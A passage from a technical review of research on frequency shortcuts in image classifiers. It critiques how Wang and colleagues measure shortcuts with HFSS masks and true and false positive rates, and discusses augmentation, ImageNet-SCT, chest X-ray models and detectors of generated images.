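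The ratio for the container ship is 2.9, and 85 of the 112 pictures that the network labelled as container ships showed something else. The ratio is about 22 for the Siamese cat and 20 for the hummingbird. By this measure, the two classes that Wang and colleagues single out give weaker evidence of class-specific information than the Siamese cat and the hummingbird, which they don't single out. This is because their rule counts false positives as evidence of a shortcut, although a network that used a class as its default answer would also produce them.

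The two rates can't show which of these explanations is right. Suppose the network labels a filtered picture of a truck "container ship". The picture may contain strong waves at frequencies that the network associates with ships, which would be a shortcut. Or the filter may have removed everything that identified the truck, and the network outputs "container ship" whenever little is left. If the first explanation is right, the mislabelled pictures should have more energy at those frequencies than the others do, which researchers could check without training anything new.

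There is some reason to suspect that the network defaults to "container ship" on filtered images. Wang and colleagues report that the top 1% of frequencies mostly correspond to horizontal and vertical lines, and that container ships have more energy than other classes at such frequencies. If the 1% maps of most classes leave a pattern of horizontal and vertical lines, an image filtered with any of them might look rather like a stack of containers. The published rates can't confirm this because they cover only how often the network predicts each label on images filtered with that label's own map, not how often it predicts "container ship" on images filtered with the truck or frog map.

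### The search can select for defaults

HFSS makes this problem worse. It ranks masks by the loss on images of one class, without checking how the network labels other images under the same mask. A mask that made the network label every image an airliner would get an excellent score for that class. Because the search tries many masks for each class and keeps the best, it could select such a mask.

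Airliners are a plausible case, since many photographs of them show a smooth shape against an almost empty sky. A mask that removed most of the detail from every picture might leave something similar, and a true positive rate of 0.88 would then be weak evidence that the remaining frequencies are specific to airliners. The large improvement over the 2023 map shows that the search finds sets of frequencies that lead to the label, but we also need the false positive rate to know whether those sets distinguish airliners from ships or trucks.

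The 2025 criterion ignores that rate. Suppose the network recognises half the images of a class from its mask. That result passes the 0.5 threshold whether the network also gives the label to half of all other filtered images or to only one in a thousand. In the first case the mask carries no information about the class, while in the second it separates the class extremely well.

The only class above 0.9 is "window screen", the fine mesh that keeps insects out. A mesh has regularly spaced lines in two directions, which concentrate its energy in a few frequencies. A network could therefore use a real property of the object to recognise the class from 5% of the spectrum, and the rate for this class would be high even in a well-controlled test.

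But a filter can also create such a pattern. If a mask keeps a scattered set of frequencies, the filtered picture is a sum of stripes that run across the whole frame, and stripes that cross in different directions can look like a mesh. A filtered photograph of a dog might then look like a dog behind a screen, or like the screen alone. The true positive rate would be just as high, since window screens would get the right label along with everything else. Mucsányi and colleagues' example is similar, because crossword puzzles are also grids and the network seemed to detect one in the mask. Whether this happened with "window screen" is an open question, which the false positive rate for that class would largely answer.

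Defaults can also hide shortcuts. ResNet18 recognised 80% of the wagons in complete pictures but none from their 5% map. The frequencies in the map may be useless for recognising wagons. But the network may normally use those frequencies and still fail on every wagon, for example because it labels all the filtered pictures as ships.

### Controls that would make the test more informative

The most obvious control is to repeat the test with random masks of the same size. If the zebra map gives a true positive rate of 0.80 and random masks give a rate near zero, the result depends on which frequencies the map contains. If random masks also give a high rate, the network probably labels many damaged images "zebra". With several dozen random masks, researchers could also estimate how unusual a given rate is, instead of choosing a threshold such as 0.1 or 0.5.

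Random masks can be an unfair control, though, because masks of equal size can keep very different amounts of a picture's energy. Under the $1/f$ rule, the lowest 5% of frequencies in a picture 224 pixels wide hold about 72% of the energy, excluding overall brightness, while a random 5% holds 5% on average. A map full of low frequencies would therefore have an advantage over a random mask of the same size. A better control would draw as many frequencies from each part of the spectrum as the real map has there, so that the masks differ in which frequencies they keep but not in how coarse those frequencies are.

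The existing maps of the other classes would also be a useful control. Researchers could filter every test image with every map and record the labels the network gives. A default label would appear under many maps and for many kinds of picture, while a frequency shortcut should appear mainly under the map of its own class. For ImageNet-10, with ten classes and ten maps, this would take 5,000 filtered images, which is very little computation compared with finding the maps.

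HFSS results also depend on which images the search uses. The best of many masks will look better on the images used to choose it than on new ones, because part of its advantage is due to chance. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the mask on training images and measuring both rates on images not used in the search. If they reserve some of those images for a second measurement, they can also check whether a class just above a threshold stays above it.

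## Model size, architecture and standard augmentation

ResNet18 is a small network, so its shortcuts might reflect limited capacity. In 2023, Wang and colleagues repeated their filtering test on the larger ResNet50. ResNet50 recognised only 16% of the zebras from its own 5% map, compared with 80% for ResNet18. They concluded that ResNet50 relied less on the zebra shortcut but had learned another one for airliners.

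### Larger networks on small datasets

Two years later, Wang and colleagues tested both networks again with HFSS, the hierarchical search that tries frequencies in sets. These are the true positive rates on filtered ImageNet-10 images:

| Class | ResNet18, 2023 map | ResNet50, 2023 map | ResNet18, HFSS mask | ResNet50, HFSS mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Airliner | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
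| Container ship | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Siamese cat | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Tailed frog | 0.14 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

With the HFSS masks, ResNet50 recognises slightly more zebras than ResNet18, and both networks do well on airliners, so the two changes apparent in the 2023 maps seem to come mostly from the detection method. The 2023 method can miss frequencies that substitute for one another, which may explain the zebra result.

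Wang and colleagues call a shortcut strong if the true positive rate is at least 0.6. By that standard, ResNet18 has six strong shortcuts and ResNet50 has five. With 50 images per class, a difference of one class is too small to attribute to capacity. ResNet50 was also less accurate here on complete images, at 86% against 92% for ResNet18, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a stronger model would behave.

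The perfect score for airliners may partly reflect a tendency to label pictures "airliner" by default. With the 2023 map, ResNet50 recognised 27 of the 50 airliners but also labelled 99 of the 450 other pictures "airliner".

On CIFAR-10, the number of strong shortcuts falls from six in ResNet18 to three in ResNet34 and two in ResNet50. The masks are larger here, at about 15% of the frequencies. But the trend depends on the threshold:

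| True positive rate of at least | ResNet18 | ResNet34 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 classes | 5 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The larger networks have fewer shortcuts, but the remaining ones can be stronger. The rate for airplanes rises from 0.71 in ResNet18 to 0.99 in ResNet34 and almost 1 in ResNet50. The same pattern could appear if a larger network labels most filtered pictures "airplane" or "bird" by default, because these two classes would then score very high and the others low. ResNet34 recognised no horses from the best horse mask, although random guessing would get 10% right, so it must consistently give filtered horses other labels.

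### Four models trained on ImageNet

Wang and colleagues also applied HFSS to four models that others had trained on ImageNet-1k: two ResNets, the vision transformer ViT-B, and CCT, a compact transformer that begins with convolutional layers. The table shows how many of the 1,000 classes exceed a given true positive rate.

| Model | 5% of frequencies, above 0.1 | 5%, above 0.5 | 5%, above 0.7 | 22% of frequencies, above 0.5 |
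|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 343 | 22 | 7 | 642 |
| ResNet50 | 421 | 33 | 5 | 782 |
| ViT-B | 520 | 54 | 7 | 820 |
| CCT | 781 | 142 | 34 | 890 |

Wang and colleagues interpret CCT's high counts as showing that it has the strongest tendency to learn shortcuts, but a model that was better at recognising filtered pictures would also have higher counts. The last column suggests that this is at least part of the explanation. It covers pictures that keep 22% of their frequencies, which Wang and colleagues found looked almost like the originals, apart from some filtering artefacts. A model that recognises most classes from such pictures is doing ordinary image recognition, yet by the true-positive criterion it has hundreds of shortcuts. The four models rank in the same order in this column as they do at 5%.

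CCT and ResNet50 both classify about 80% of complete ImageNet images correctly, so accuracy on complete images can't explain the gap in their counts. But CCT is more accurate on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions to the images, scoring 58% against 49% for ResNet50. This robustness could raise CCT's count without making it depend on fewer frequencies in complete images. Wang and colleagues instead suggest that using these frequencies alongside other features helps make CCT robust, and the counts are consistent with both explanations.

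Size doesn't explain the ranking either, since CCT is much smaller than ViT-B. The other three models are nearly equal at the 0.7 threshold, so the rise from ResNet18 to ViT-B comes mostly from weak shortcuts. The models may also differ in training, including augmentation, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of training from those of architecture.

"Window screen" is the class with the highest rate in ResNet18. The model recognised 66% of the complete window screen photographs but 94% of the filtered ones, and ResNet50 and ViT-B behaved similarly. Wang and colleagues conclude that these models rely mainly on the frequencies in the mask. Filtering may also have removed the scene behind the screen, which could lead a model to choose another label, or added a mesh-like pattern that all three models respond to.

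### Do masks transfer between architectures?

If frequency shortcuts come from the data, different architectures should learn some of the same ones. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained ViT-B on ImageNet-10 and filtered the test images with maps from a ResNet18 trained with stylised images (SIN, short for Stylized-ImageNet). These are photographs repainted in the style of randomly chosen paintings, which replaces the natural textures but keeps the shapes. Each cell gives the true positive rate, followed by the false positive rate.

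| Class | ResNet18 with SIN, on its own maps | ViT-B, on the same maps |
|---|---|---|
| Siamese cat | 0.98 / 0.547 | 0.82 / 0.220 |
| Container ship | 0.06 / 0.062 | 0.92 / 0.247 |
| Golden retriever | 0.60 / 0.082 | 0.72 / 0.058 |
| Trailer truck | 0.10 / 0.013 | 0.60 / 0.033 |
| Zebra | 0.06 / 0.002 | 0.46 / 0.029 |

Wang and colleagues identify shortcuts in ViT-B for the Siamese cat and the container ship, and say that ViT-B can exploit the shortcuts learned by the ResNet. The second claim can't be right for the container ship. The ResNet recognised only 3 of the 50 ships from the frequencies in its own map, while ViT-B recognised 46. The ResNet therefore had no ship shortcut for ViT-B to exploit, at least in those frequencies.

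ViT-B outperforms the ResNet on the ResNet's own maps for eight of the ten classes. This looks more like a general ability to recognise pictures from 5% of their frequencies than the transfer of particular shortcuts. The Siamese cat may still be a case of transfer, since both networks have high rates for it.

This test also lacks a control with random masks that match the ResNet's maps in coarseness. If ViT-B recognised 92% of the ships through those masks too, the ResNet's choice of frequencies would be irrelevant. The same control would help interpret the ImageNet counts, because it would show how well each model recognises filtered pictures in general.

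### What augmentation does to whole frequency bands

Research on augmentation and image frequency began as work on robustness. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) added waves of a single frequency to CIFAR-10 test images and measured how often a network misclassified them. An ordinary network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adding random Gaussian noise to the training images made it much less sensitive to high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest. Adversarial training, which uses small image changes chosen to mislead the network, had the same effects.

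The same trade-off appears with more realistic corruptions. These are accuracies in per cent, averaged over five levels of severity:

| Training | Shot noise | Fog | Contrast change | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68 | 90 | 82 | 77 |
| Gaussian noise | 92 | 72 | 57 | 83 |
| Adversarial | 83 | 73 | 77 | 81 |
| AutoAugment | 78 | 95 | 95 | 86 |

Shot noise has a relatively large share of high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect low ones. Yin and colleagues explain the results by saying that noise and adversarial training make a network rely more on low frequencies, and therefore more vulnerable to changes in them.

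AutoAugment applies a mix of image transformations that an automatic search selected for accuracy on ordinary test images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations because the benchmark tests those directly. This reduced version still improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation. In the single-wave test, however, AutoAugment made the network less robust at some frequencies.

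Training on the frequencies that a corruption affects doesn't always help. When Yin and colleagues trained on noise that matched fog's average strength at each frequency, accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) points out that random changes to low frequencies destroy the natural statistics of an image. Yin and colleagues suspect that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because low frequencies carry more of the information it needs.

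*Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) concludes that diverse mixtures of augmentations improve overall robustness, whereas targeted augmentations are subject to the trade-off, and it finds AugMix particularly effective. AugMix blends several altered copies of an image into one and penalises the network when its predictions for the original and blended versions differ.

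All these results are averages over classes, which can hide a shortcut for a single class.

### What augmentation does to single classes

Wang and colleagues trained ResNet18 on ImageNet-10 with AutoAugment, AugMix and SIN, and computed new maps for each network. None of these augmentations targets shortcut frequencies, unlike the later *DFM-X* (2023). The table cells again show true and false positive rates.

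| Class and map size | No extra augmentation | AutoAugment | AugMix | SIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, 5% | 0.80 / 0.118 | 0.26 / 0.009 | 0.16 / 0.007 | 0.06 / 0.002 |
| Zebra, 10% | 0.90 / 0.116 | 0.64 / 0.029 | 0.68 / 0.002 | 0.66 / 0.049 |
| Container ship, 5% | 0.54 / 0.189 | 0.18 / 0.062 | 0.88 / 0.244 | 0.06 / 0.062 |
| Container ship, 10% | 0.84 / 0.231 | 0.02 / 0.009 | 0.90 / 0.198 | 0.08 / 0.067 |
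| Siamese cat, 5% | 0.80 / 0.036 | 0.22 / 0.007 | 0.34 / 0.027 | 0.98 / 0.547 |
| Siamese cat, 10% | 0.92 / 0.056 | 0.66 / 0.127 | 0.84 / 0.060 | 0.88 / 0.104 |

With only the top 5% of frequencies, all three augmentations seem to remove most of the zebra shortcut. With the top 10%, however, each network recognises about two-thirds of the zebras. The augmented networks may therefore use more frequencies to recognise zebras, so that the top 5% are no longer enough. That would be a smaller change than losing the shortcut altogether.

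Whether a shortcut remains at 10% depends on the definition. With AugMix, the network recognised 34 of the 50 zebras and labelled only 1 of the 450 other pictures "zebra". It therefore has a strong shortcut under the 2025 criterion but none under the 2023 criterion, which requires a high false positive rate.

AugMix has the opposite effect on container ships, raising the true positive rate from 0.54 to 0.88 with a 5% map. Wang and colleagues say AugMix worsens the shortcut. With a 1% map, the same network recognised 94% of the ships but also labelled 64% of the other pictures "container ship". With so small a map, "container ship" looks like a default label for pictures with very little left in them. The 5% result is better evidence of a shortcut, because the true positive rate is 3.6 times the false positive rate.

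AutoAugment weakens the ship shortcut more convincingly, because its rate stays below 0.2 for maps of 1%, 5% and 10%. On complete images, the network still recognises 94% of ships, but its average accuracy fell from 92% to 86%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that SIN produced a shape-based shortcut for Siamese cats. SIN makes texture unreliable, and Siamese cat photographs have more low-frequency energy than those of other classes, so a coarse outline is a plausible cue. But 246 of the 295 filtered pictures that the network labelled "Siamese cat" showed something else. If the map leaves only a soft blob, the network may have learned the rough shape of a cat, or it may label any soft blob a Siamese cat. When 10% of the frequencies are kept, the false positive rate drops from 0.55 to 0.10 and the network still recognises 88% of the cats, so it can evidently distinguish cats from other shapes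 with a little more detail.

He and colleagues argue that AugMix and style augmentation increase the use of frequency shortcuts. They average the true and false positive rates over the ten classes, and their averages match those from the 2023 results, so this is not independent evidence. The average true positive rate falls from 0.286 without augmentation to 0.242 with AugMix and 0.250 with stylised images. Only the false positive rate rises, from 0.041 without augmentation to 0.046 with AugMix and 0.090 with stylised images. The increase with stylised images comes entirely from the Siamese cat class. Without that class, the average is 0.039 with stylised images and 0.041 without augmentation.

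He and colleagues leave AutoAugment out of their comparison. Its averages, calculated from the same 2023 results, are 0.072 and 0.011, lower than those of any network they compare. They also acknowledge that this way of measuring shortcuts has not yet been tested for robustness.

### Weight decay and dropout

Standard training also includes regularisers, which discourage a network from fitting its training set too closely. Weight decay penalises large weights, and dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. In the preprint *Frequency Regularization*, Lu (2025) examined how they affect the first-layer kernels of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The kernels' high-frequency energy grew to 5.5 times its starting value without either regulariser, compared with 2.4 times with weight decay and 2.6 times with dropout.

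Lu concludes that weight decay acts as a low-pass filter, but the measurement doesn't establish this. Weight decay shrinks weights in general, and the measure doesn't compare high frequencies with low ones. A supporting experiment, in which a network fits a sum of three sine waves, does show that weight decay affects some frequencies more than others, but these are response frequencies, not image frequencies.

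The robustness results also don't match weight decay acting as a simple low-pass filter. The network with weight decay did over 6 percentage points better than the unregularised one on low-resolution images, as expected from a bias towards low frequencies. But its accuracy fell faster under Gaussian noise, whereas Yin and colleagues found that networks biased towards low frequencies handled noise better. The preprint includes no test for shortcuts in individual classes, and a kernel of 3 by 3 pixels is too small to single out the narrow sets of frequencies that make up a mask. All the ImageNet-10 ResNets discussed here were trained with weight decay at a tenth of Lu's strength, which didn't prevent the results that Wang and colleagues count as shortcuts.

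Another preprint, *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026), studies networks that learn without class labels by matching differently altered versions of the same picture. With a wide range of augmentations, these networks were more sensitive to higher image frequencies but ignored frequencies with little energy. The choice of augmentation, training length and weight decay changed how far this sensitivity extended, but not the general pattern.

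## How shortcuts affect accuracy on out-of-distribution data

Larger networks and standard augmentation don't reliably remove frequency shortcuts, but it isn't obvious how much harm the shortcuts do. A cue learned from the training set still works when new pictures keep the same link between frequencies and class. For example, zebras have stripes in photographs from any camera and usually in drawings, but a plain wooden toy zebra may have none.

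### When a shortcut carries over

Suppose a network labels a picture "zebra" 95% of the time when it contains a certain stripe pattern. Of the zebras without the pattern, it recognises 30% from other features. If $a$ is the share of zebra pictures that contain the pattern, then

$$\text{true positive rate}=0.95\,a+0.30\,(1-a)$$

The network recognises 94% of the zebras in a set of photographs where 98% of them show the pattern, but 43% in a set of toys and sculptures where only 20% do. The false positive rate depends on how many of the pictures without zebras contain the pattern. In a catalogue where half of the clothes and cushions have zebra stripes, the network would label nearly half of the items "zebra".

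In new data, the shortcut's cue may appear with the same class, be absent, or appear with a different class. If it appears with the same class, the shortcut doesn't reduce accuracy, so accuracy doesn't show whether the network could have classified the images without it. If the cue is absent, the network must rely on whatever else it has learned. A cue that appears with a different class is worse, because it leads the network toward a wrong answer. These cases all test the same model on new data, whereas the earlier test examined whether ViT-B could use a ResNet's maps.

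Image datasets differ enough that frequency shortcuts could affect accuracy on new data. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) trains networks to name the dataset an image came from, and reports high accuracy from low-pass images alone and from high-pass images alone, at most cut-offs. Datasets therefore have recognisable statistics in both frequency ranges, although this doesn't show that the link between frequencies and object classes changes from one dataset to the next.

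### An early test with filtered images

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, wanted pictures that people recognise as easily as the originals but that have different frequency statistics. They made two altered versions of CIFAR-10. One keeps only frequencies up to 11 cycles per image. The other lacks a random tenth of the frequencies, using the same random mask for every picture. They then trained a 200-layer ResNet on one version at a time and tested it on all of them. These are the error rates in per cent:

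| Trained on | Complete images | Low-pass images | Randomly filtered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete images | 5.2 | 23.4 | 11.3 |
| Low-pass images | 6.4 | 7.1 | 17.1 |
| Randomly filtered images | 6.5 | 34.2 | 5.9 |
| All three | 5.4 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

The network trained on complete images made more than four times as many errors once low-pass filtering removed the fine detail. A network trained on the low-pass images got 93% right, so the first network had learned to use detail it didn't need. A 92-layer version made errors on 25.8% of the low-pass images, only slightly more than the 200-layer network, so doubling the depth helped little. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the 200-layer network's errors rose from 1.9% to 8.3%.

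Jo and Bengio interpret these results as evidence that networks learn surface statistics rather than abstract concepts. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because fine detail such as fur or feathers is part of the object, and a network that uses it sensibly will also do worse when a filter removes it. They base their claim that people recognise the filtered pictures just as well on example images, not on a test with human observers.

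Training on all three versions closed most of the gap. Jo and Bengio suspected that the network had merely adapted to three kinds of statistics rather than learned anything more abstract.

### ImageNet-SCT

In 2023, Wang and colleagues built a test set based on the shortcuts they had found in individual classes. ImageNet-SCT (ShortCut Tests) has ten classes of 70 images each, in seven styles: art, cartoon, DeviantArt (an online art community), painting, sculpture, sketch and toy. Each class is related to one in ImageNet-10, and when a network trained on ImageNet-10 gives an image the related label, its answer counts as correct. For example, the correct label is "zebra" for a horse, "container ship" for a fishing vessel, "Siamese cat" for a tabby cat and "trailer truck" for a fire truck.

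The researchers looked for similar shapes for most pairs, but for similar textures for military aircraft, cars and fishing vessels. Horses have the shape of a zebra without the stripes, so they test what happens when a texture cue is absent. Fishing vessels test what happens when a texture cue is still present, and tabby cats do the same for a shape cue. None of the ten classes was designed to carry another class's cue.

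The table gives the share of pictures that received the related label:

| Model | Average of all ten classes | Horse | Fishing vessel | Tabby cat | Fire truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| ResNet18, AutoAugment | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| ResNet18, AugMix | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| ResNet18, SIN | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
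| ResNet50 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| VGG16 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The same networks average between 86% and 92% on ImageNet-10. Both the objects and the styles are new, so the drop has at least two causes that the test can't separate.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the zebra shortcut makes the networks fail on horses. They also conclude that fishing vessels and tabby cats score above average because their cues are still present, which gives a false impression of good generalisation.

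The claim about tabby cats doesn't match the table. Tabby cats score below the average in five of the six models. The exception is the network trained on stylised images (SIN), where their printed score is 0.4914 and the average is 0.4871. That score is probably a misprint for 0.4714, which would put tabby cats below average in every model. With 70 images, a score can be 33/70 = 0.4714 or 34/70 = 0.4857, but not 0.4914, and only 0.4714 agrees with the printed average.

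Fishing vessels beat the average in five models, but most of the leads are small. A score of 0.43 from 70 images has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.32 to 0.55. The horses also pull the average down. Without them, fishing vessels lead in only four models, and AugMix is not among them, although it produced the strongest ship shortcut on ImageNet-10. The lead is largest in the SIN network, which recognised only 6% of container ships from its own ship map. Fishing vessels may simply be easy to match, since "container ship" is the only watercraft among the ten labels.

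The researchers also filtered ImageNet-SCT with the 5% maps from ImageNet-10, which is a more direct test of whether the ship frequencies carry over. The next table shows how often each network answered "container ship" when only its ship frequencies remained:

| Model | Container ships (ImageNet-10) | Fishing vessels | All other ImageNet-SCT pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
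| ResNet18, AutoAugment | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| ResNet18, AugMix | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| ResNet18, SIN | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| ResNet50 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| VGG16 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

If these frequencies also marked ships in the new pictures, fishing vessels should get the label more often than horses or trucks. They clearly do in the AugMix network and ResNet50. In ResNet18, where the container ship shortcut was first found, fishing vessels get the label less often than the other pictures, so the network's above-average score on complete fishing vessels must come from something else. The cue transfers best in the AugMix network but adds almost nothing to its score on complete pictures.

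The SIN network's cat shortcut carries over unhelpfully. When given only the cat map's frequencies, the network labelled 93% of the tabby cats "Siamese cat", along with 74% of the other images.

Fire trucks score above average in all six models. Wang and colleagues call them a good example of generalisation and attribute the result to the lack of a shortcut for trailer trucks, which left the networks to learn more of the object. Cars fit this explanation because they also score above average in every model, and the filtering test found no shortcut for wagons. But ResNet18 has no identified shortcut for airliners or oxen either, and it scores below average on military aircraft and Holstein cattle. Part of the high score for fire trucks may come from how often ResNet18 predicts the truck label, which it gave to 43 fire trucks and 49 other pictures. By comparison, it gave the "container ship"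 label to 30 fishing vessels and 15 other pictures.

Something similar happens with ResNet50's airliner shortcut. The model scores above average on military aircraft, but it also labels 91 pictures of other things "airliner", making this its most common wrong label.

### Are stripes a shortcut?

The horse images give the most dramatic result in ImageNet-SCT, but it's unclear what their scores measure. All six networks fail on them, although only the plain ResNet18 had a strong zebra shortcut with a 5% map. Wang and colleagues take the augmented networks' failure as a sign that these networks still have the shortcut, but it could equally mean that a network fails on horses with or without one.

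Together, the six networks labelled 10 of 420 horse pictures (2.4%) "zebra", compared with 1.7% of all the other pictures. A horse's resemblance to a zebra therefore had almost no effect on how often the networks used that label.

"Zebra" is only the nearest of ten wrong labels for a horse, so a network isn't at fault for not choosing it. ImageNet-1k has a separate horse class, "sorrel", and under those labels calling a horse "zebra" would be a mistake. A network that required both a horse-like outline and stripes could recognize zebras very well and still score zero on this test. We therefore can't tell from the low scores whether a network has learned only stripes or has learned what a zebra is.

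Stripes also do not fit every definition of a shortcut. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework for finding shortcuts in medical imaging, defines them as non-causal, task-irrelevant signals that predict the label in training data but become unstable when the data change. Stripes are relevant to whether an animal is a zebra and stable from one photograph to the next, so by this definition they are an ordinary feature of the class.

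Pictures of stripes without a zebra give better evidence that the network relies on stripes as a shortcut. In an informal test by Wang and colleagues, the network's confidence in "zebra" was 99.8% for a picture of zebra-patterned clothes and 2.1% for a picture of a horse. When the two pictures were blended, the confidence was 21% with the clothes making up 20% of the blend and 97% with the clothes making up 40%. Adding the horse never raised the confidence above that for the clothes alone, so there's no sign that its shape helped.

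The test covers only one pair of pictures, but it suggests a reasonable way to tell a shortcut from a proper feature. Stripes are a proper feature of zebras, and they become a shortcut when the classifier treats them as enough to identify one. Testing for this requires zebras without stripes and other striped things, and a horse is neither. Tabby cats have stripes of a kind, but ResNet18 can have labelled at most 12 of the 70 tabby cats "zebra", because it wrongly gave that label to only 12 images in the whole test set. If ResNet18 does rely on stripes, they have to be fairly similar to a zebra's.

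### Shortcut classes in ImageNet-1k

Wang and colleagues (2025) used test sets with the same labels as ImageNet-1k, so they did not have to match classes between datasets. They used HFSS to find the classes with a frequency shortcut, then compared the models' accuracy on these classes and on the rest.

| Test | Contents | Accuracy of shortcut classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2 | 10,000 new photographs, gathered by repeating the original collection procedure | higher than the others |
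| ImageNet-C | the ImageNet validation photographs with 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage, each at five strengths | higher |
| Simple adversarial attack | photographs with small pixel changes calculated to mislead the network | higher |
| ImageNet-Sketch | about 50,000 black-and-white drawings of all 1,000 classes | about the same |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes | lower |

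Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to texture. New photographs keep the textures of the training set, and so do most damaged ones, at least when the damage is mild. Artists and toymakers often replace these textures. On this account, the cue mostly still appears with its class in the first three tests but is often missing from ImageNet-R. A shortcut would then raise accuracy on a benchmark made of photographs, and a researcher looking only at that benchmark would have no reason to suspect one.

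The same study compares whole models. CCT, which has far more shortcut classes than ResNet50, scores 57.73% on ImageNet-C, against 48.85% for ResNet50. But with only two models, any other difference between them could also explain the gap in robustness. To isolate the role of shortcuts, researchers would need to hold architecture and training fixed and vary only how well a small set of frequencies predicts the label.

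### Shortcut classes may simply be easier

Comparing classes within one model avoids that problem, but some classes are easier than others for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, and models tend to be more accurate on easy classes in every test.

Suppose a model correctly classifies 85% of the images in shortcut classes and 75% in the others, and a corruption then makes it misclassify 30% of the images it had got right in each group. Its accuracy falls to 59.5% in the shortcut classes and 52.5% in the others. The shortcut classes are still seven points ahead, although the shortcuts played no part.

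The way HFSS identifies shortcuts makes this kind of difference likely, because a model that struggles with complete images of a class will rarely recognise many filtered ones. ImageNet-C has another weakness as a test, because its images are corrupted copies of the validation photographs. If a class's 50 validation photographs happen to be unusually clear, a model may do well on both the filtered and the corrupted versions. ImageNet-v2 is a better check because its photographs are new.

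Default labels could add to the advantage on ImageNet-C. If a class passed the HFSS test only because the model assigns its label to many odd-looking images, the same tendency would raise that class's accuracy on noisy or blurred images and lower the accuracy of other classes.

None of this explains the ImageNet-R result, where the shortcut classes fall behind. If they were merely easier, they should still be ahead. In the example, if both groups lost 60% of their correct answers, their accuracies would be 34% and 30%. The shortcut classes would have to lose more than 65% of theirs to fall below 30%. Something must therefore hurt them more than the other classes when the test images are renditions instead of photographs, and reliance on texture is a plausible cause. This makes the reversal stronger evidence than the three results in favour of shortcut classes.

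ImageNet-R is also a limited test because it covers only a fifth of the ImageNet classes. ResNet18 has 22 classes above the 0.5 threshold, and if these were spread evenly, only about four would be in ImageNet-R. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would raise that number to about 69, but many of those shortcuts are weak. Objects known mainly by their texture may also be hard to depict in embroidery or plastic, in which case people would find those pictures harder to recognize too.

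Two things could explain the tie on ImageNet-Sketch. Drawings have no colour and little surface texture, but they can still include stripes, spots or a mesh, so some shortcut cues may survive. Alternatively, the shortcut classes may have lost their cue but kept the general advantage of being easy, so that the two effects cancelled out. ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 classes, and restricting it to the 200 in ImageNet-R would show how much of the difference between the results on the two datasets comes from the choice of classes.

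### X-rays from other hospitals

Close replications of either study by other groups are hard to find. The most closely related recent work is in medical imaging and the detection of generated images, where a reliable cue often comes from the equipment or software that produced the image.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanner artefacts, acquisition protocols and hospital workflows among the sources of shortcuts in medical models. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* cites COVID-19 detectors that relied on two visible cues, text markers and image borders. A scanner's typical sharpness and noise are much harder to see, but they change the frequency content of every image. If one hospital's scanner is used mostly on sick patients, those frequencies predict the disease there but may not elsewhere.

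In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) looked for errors that cluster by frequency content. They trained networks on X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection to detect three conditions, one at a time, and added three collections from elsewhere for testing. They averaged each image's amplitude spectrum in rings around the centre to get a profile from low to high frequencies, then grouped images with similarly shaped profiles.

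The networks' performance varied more between these groups than between random groups with the same size and share of sick patients, in some cases nearly twice as much. Grouping by the shape of the profile separated good from bad performance better than grouping by the absolute strength of the frequencies. The result held for three convolutional architectures.

That comparison pools images from all four collections. Grouping images by similar spectra may partly sort them by hospital, and the hospitals also differ in their patients and in how they label images. The random groups don't control for this. Halimi and colleagues also found differences within single collections, where results were often much worse for images with unusual profiles, but sometimes better. These findings can help a hospital identify images on which a model is less reliable. They aren't a test for frequency shortcuts,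 because Halimi and colleagues never changed an image's frequencies to see whether the prediction changed.

### Detectors of generated images

Programs that detect AI-generated pictures provide much more direct evidence, because researchers can add or remove the cue at will. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) describes the traces that image generators leave in the spectrum. One older family of generators leaves regular spikes or checkerboard patterns, and the diffusion models that followed leave similar but subtler traces. Compressing, blurring or resizing a picture can weaken or remove such traces, according to the same paper. *CO-SPY* (2025) compared spectra before and after JPEG compression and found that compression greatly reduced the high-frequency differences between real and synthetic images, so saving a picture in another format can remove the cue.

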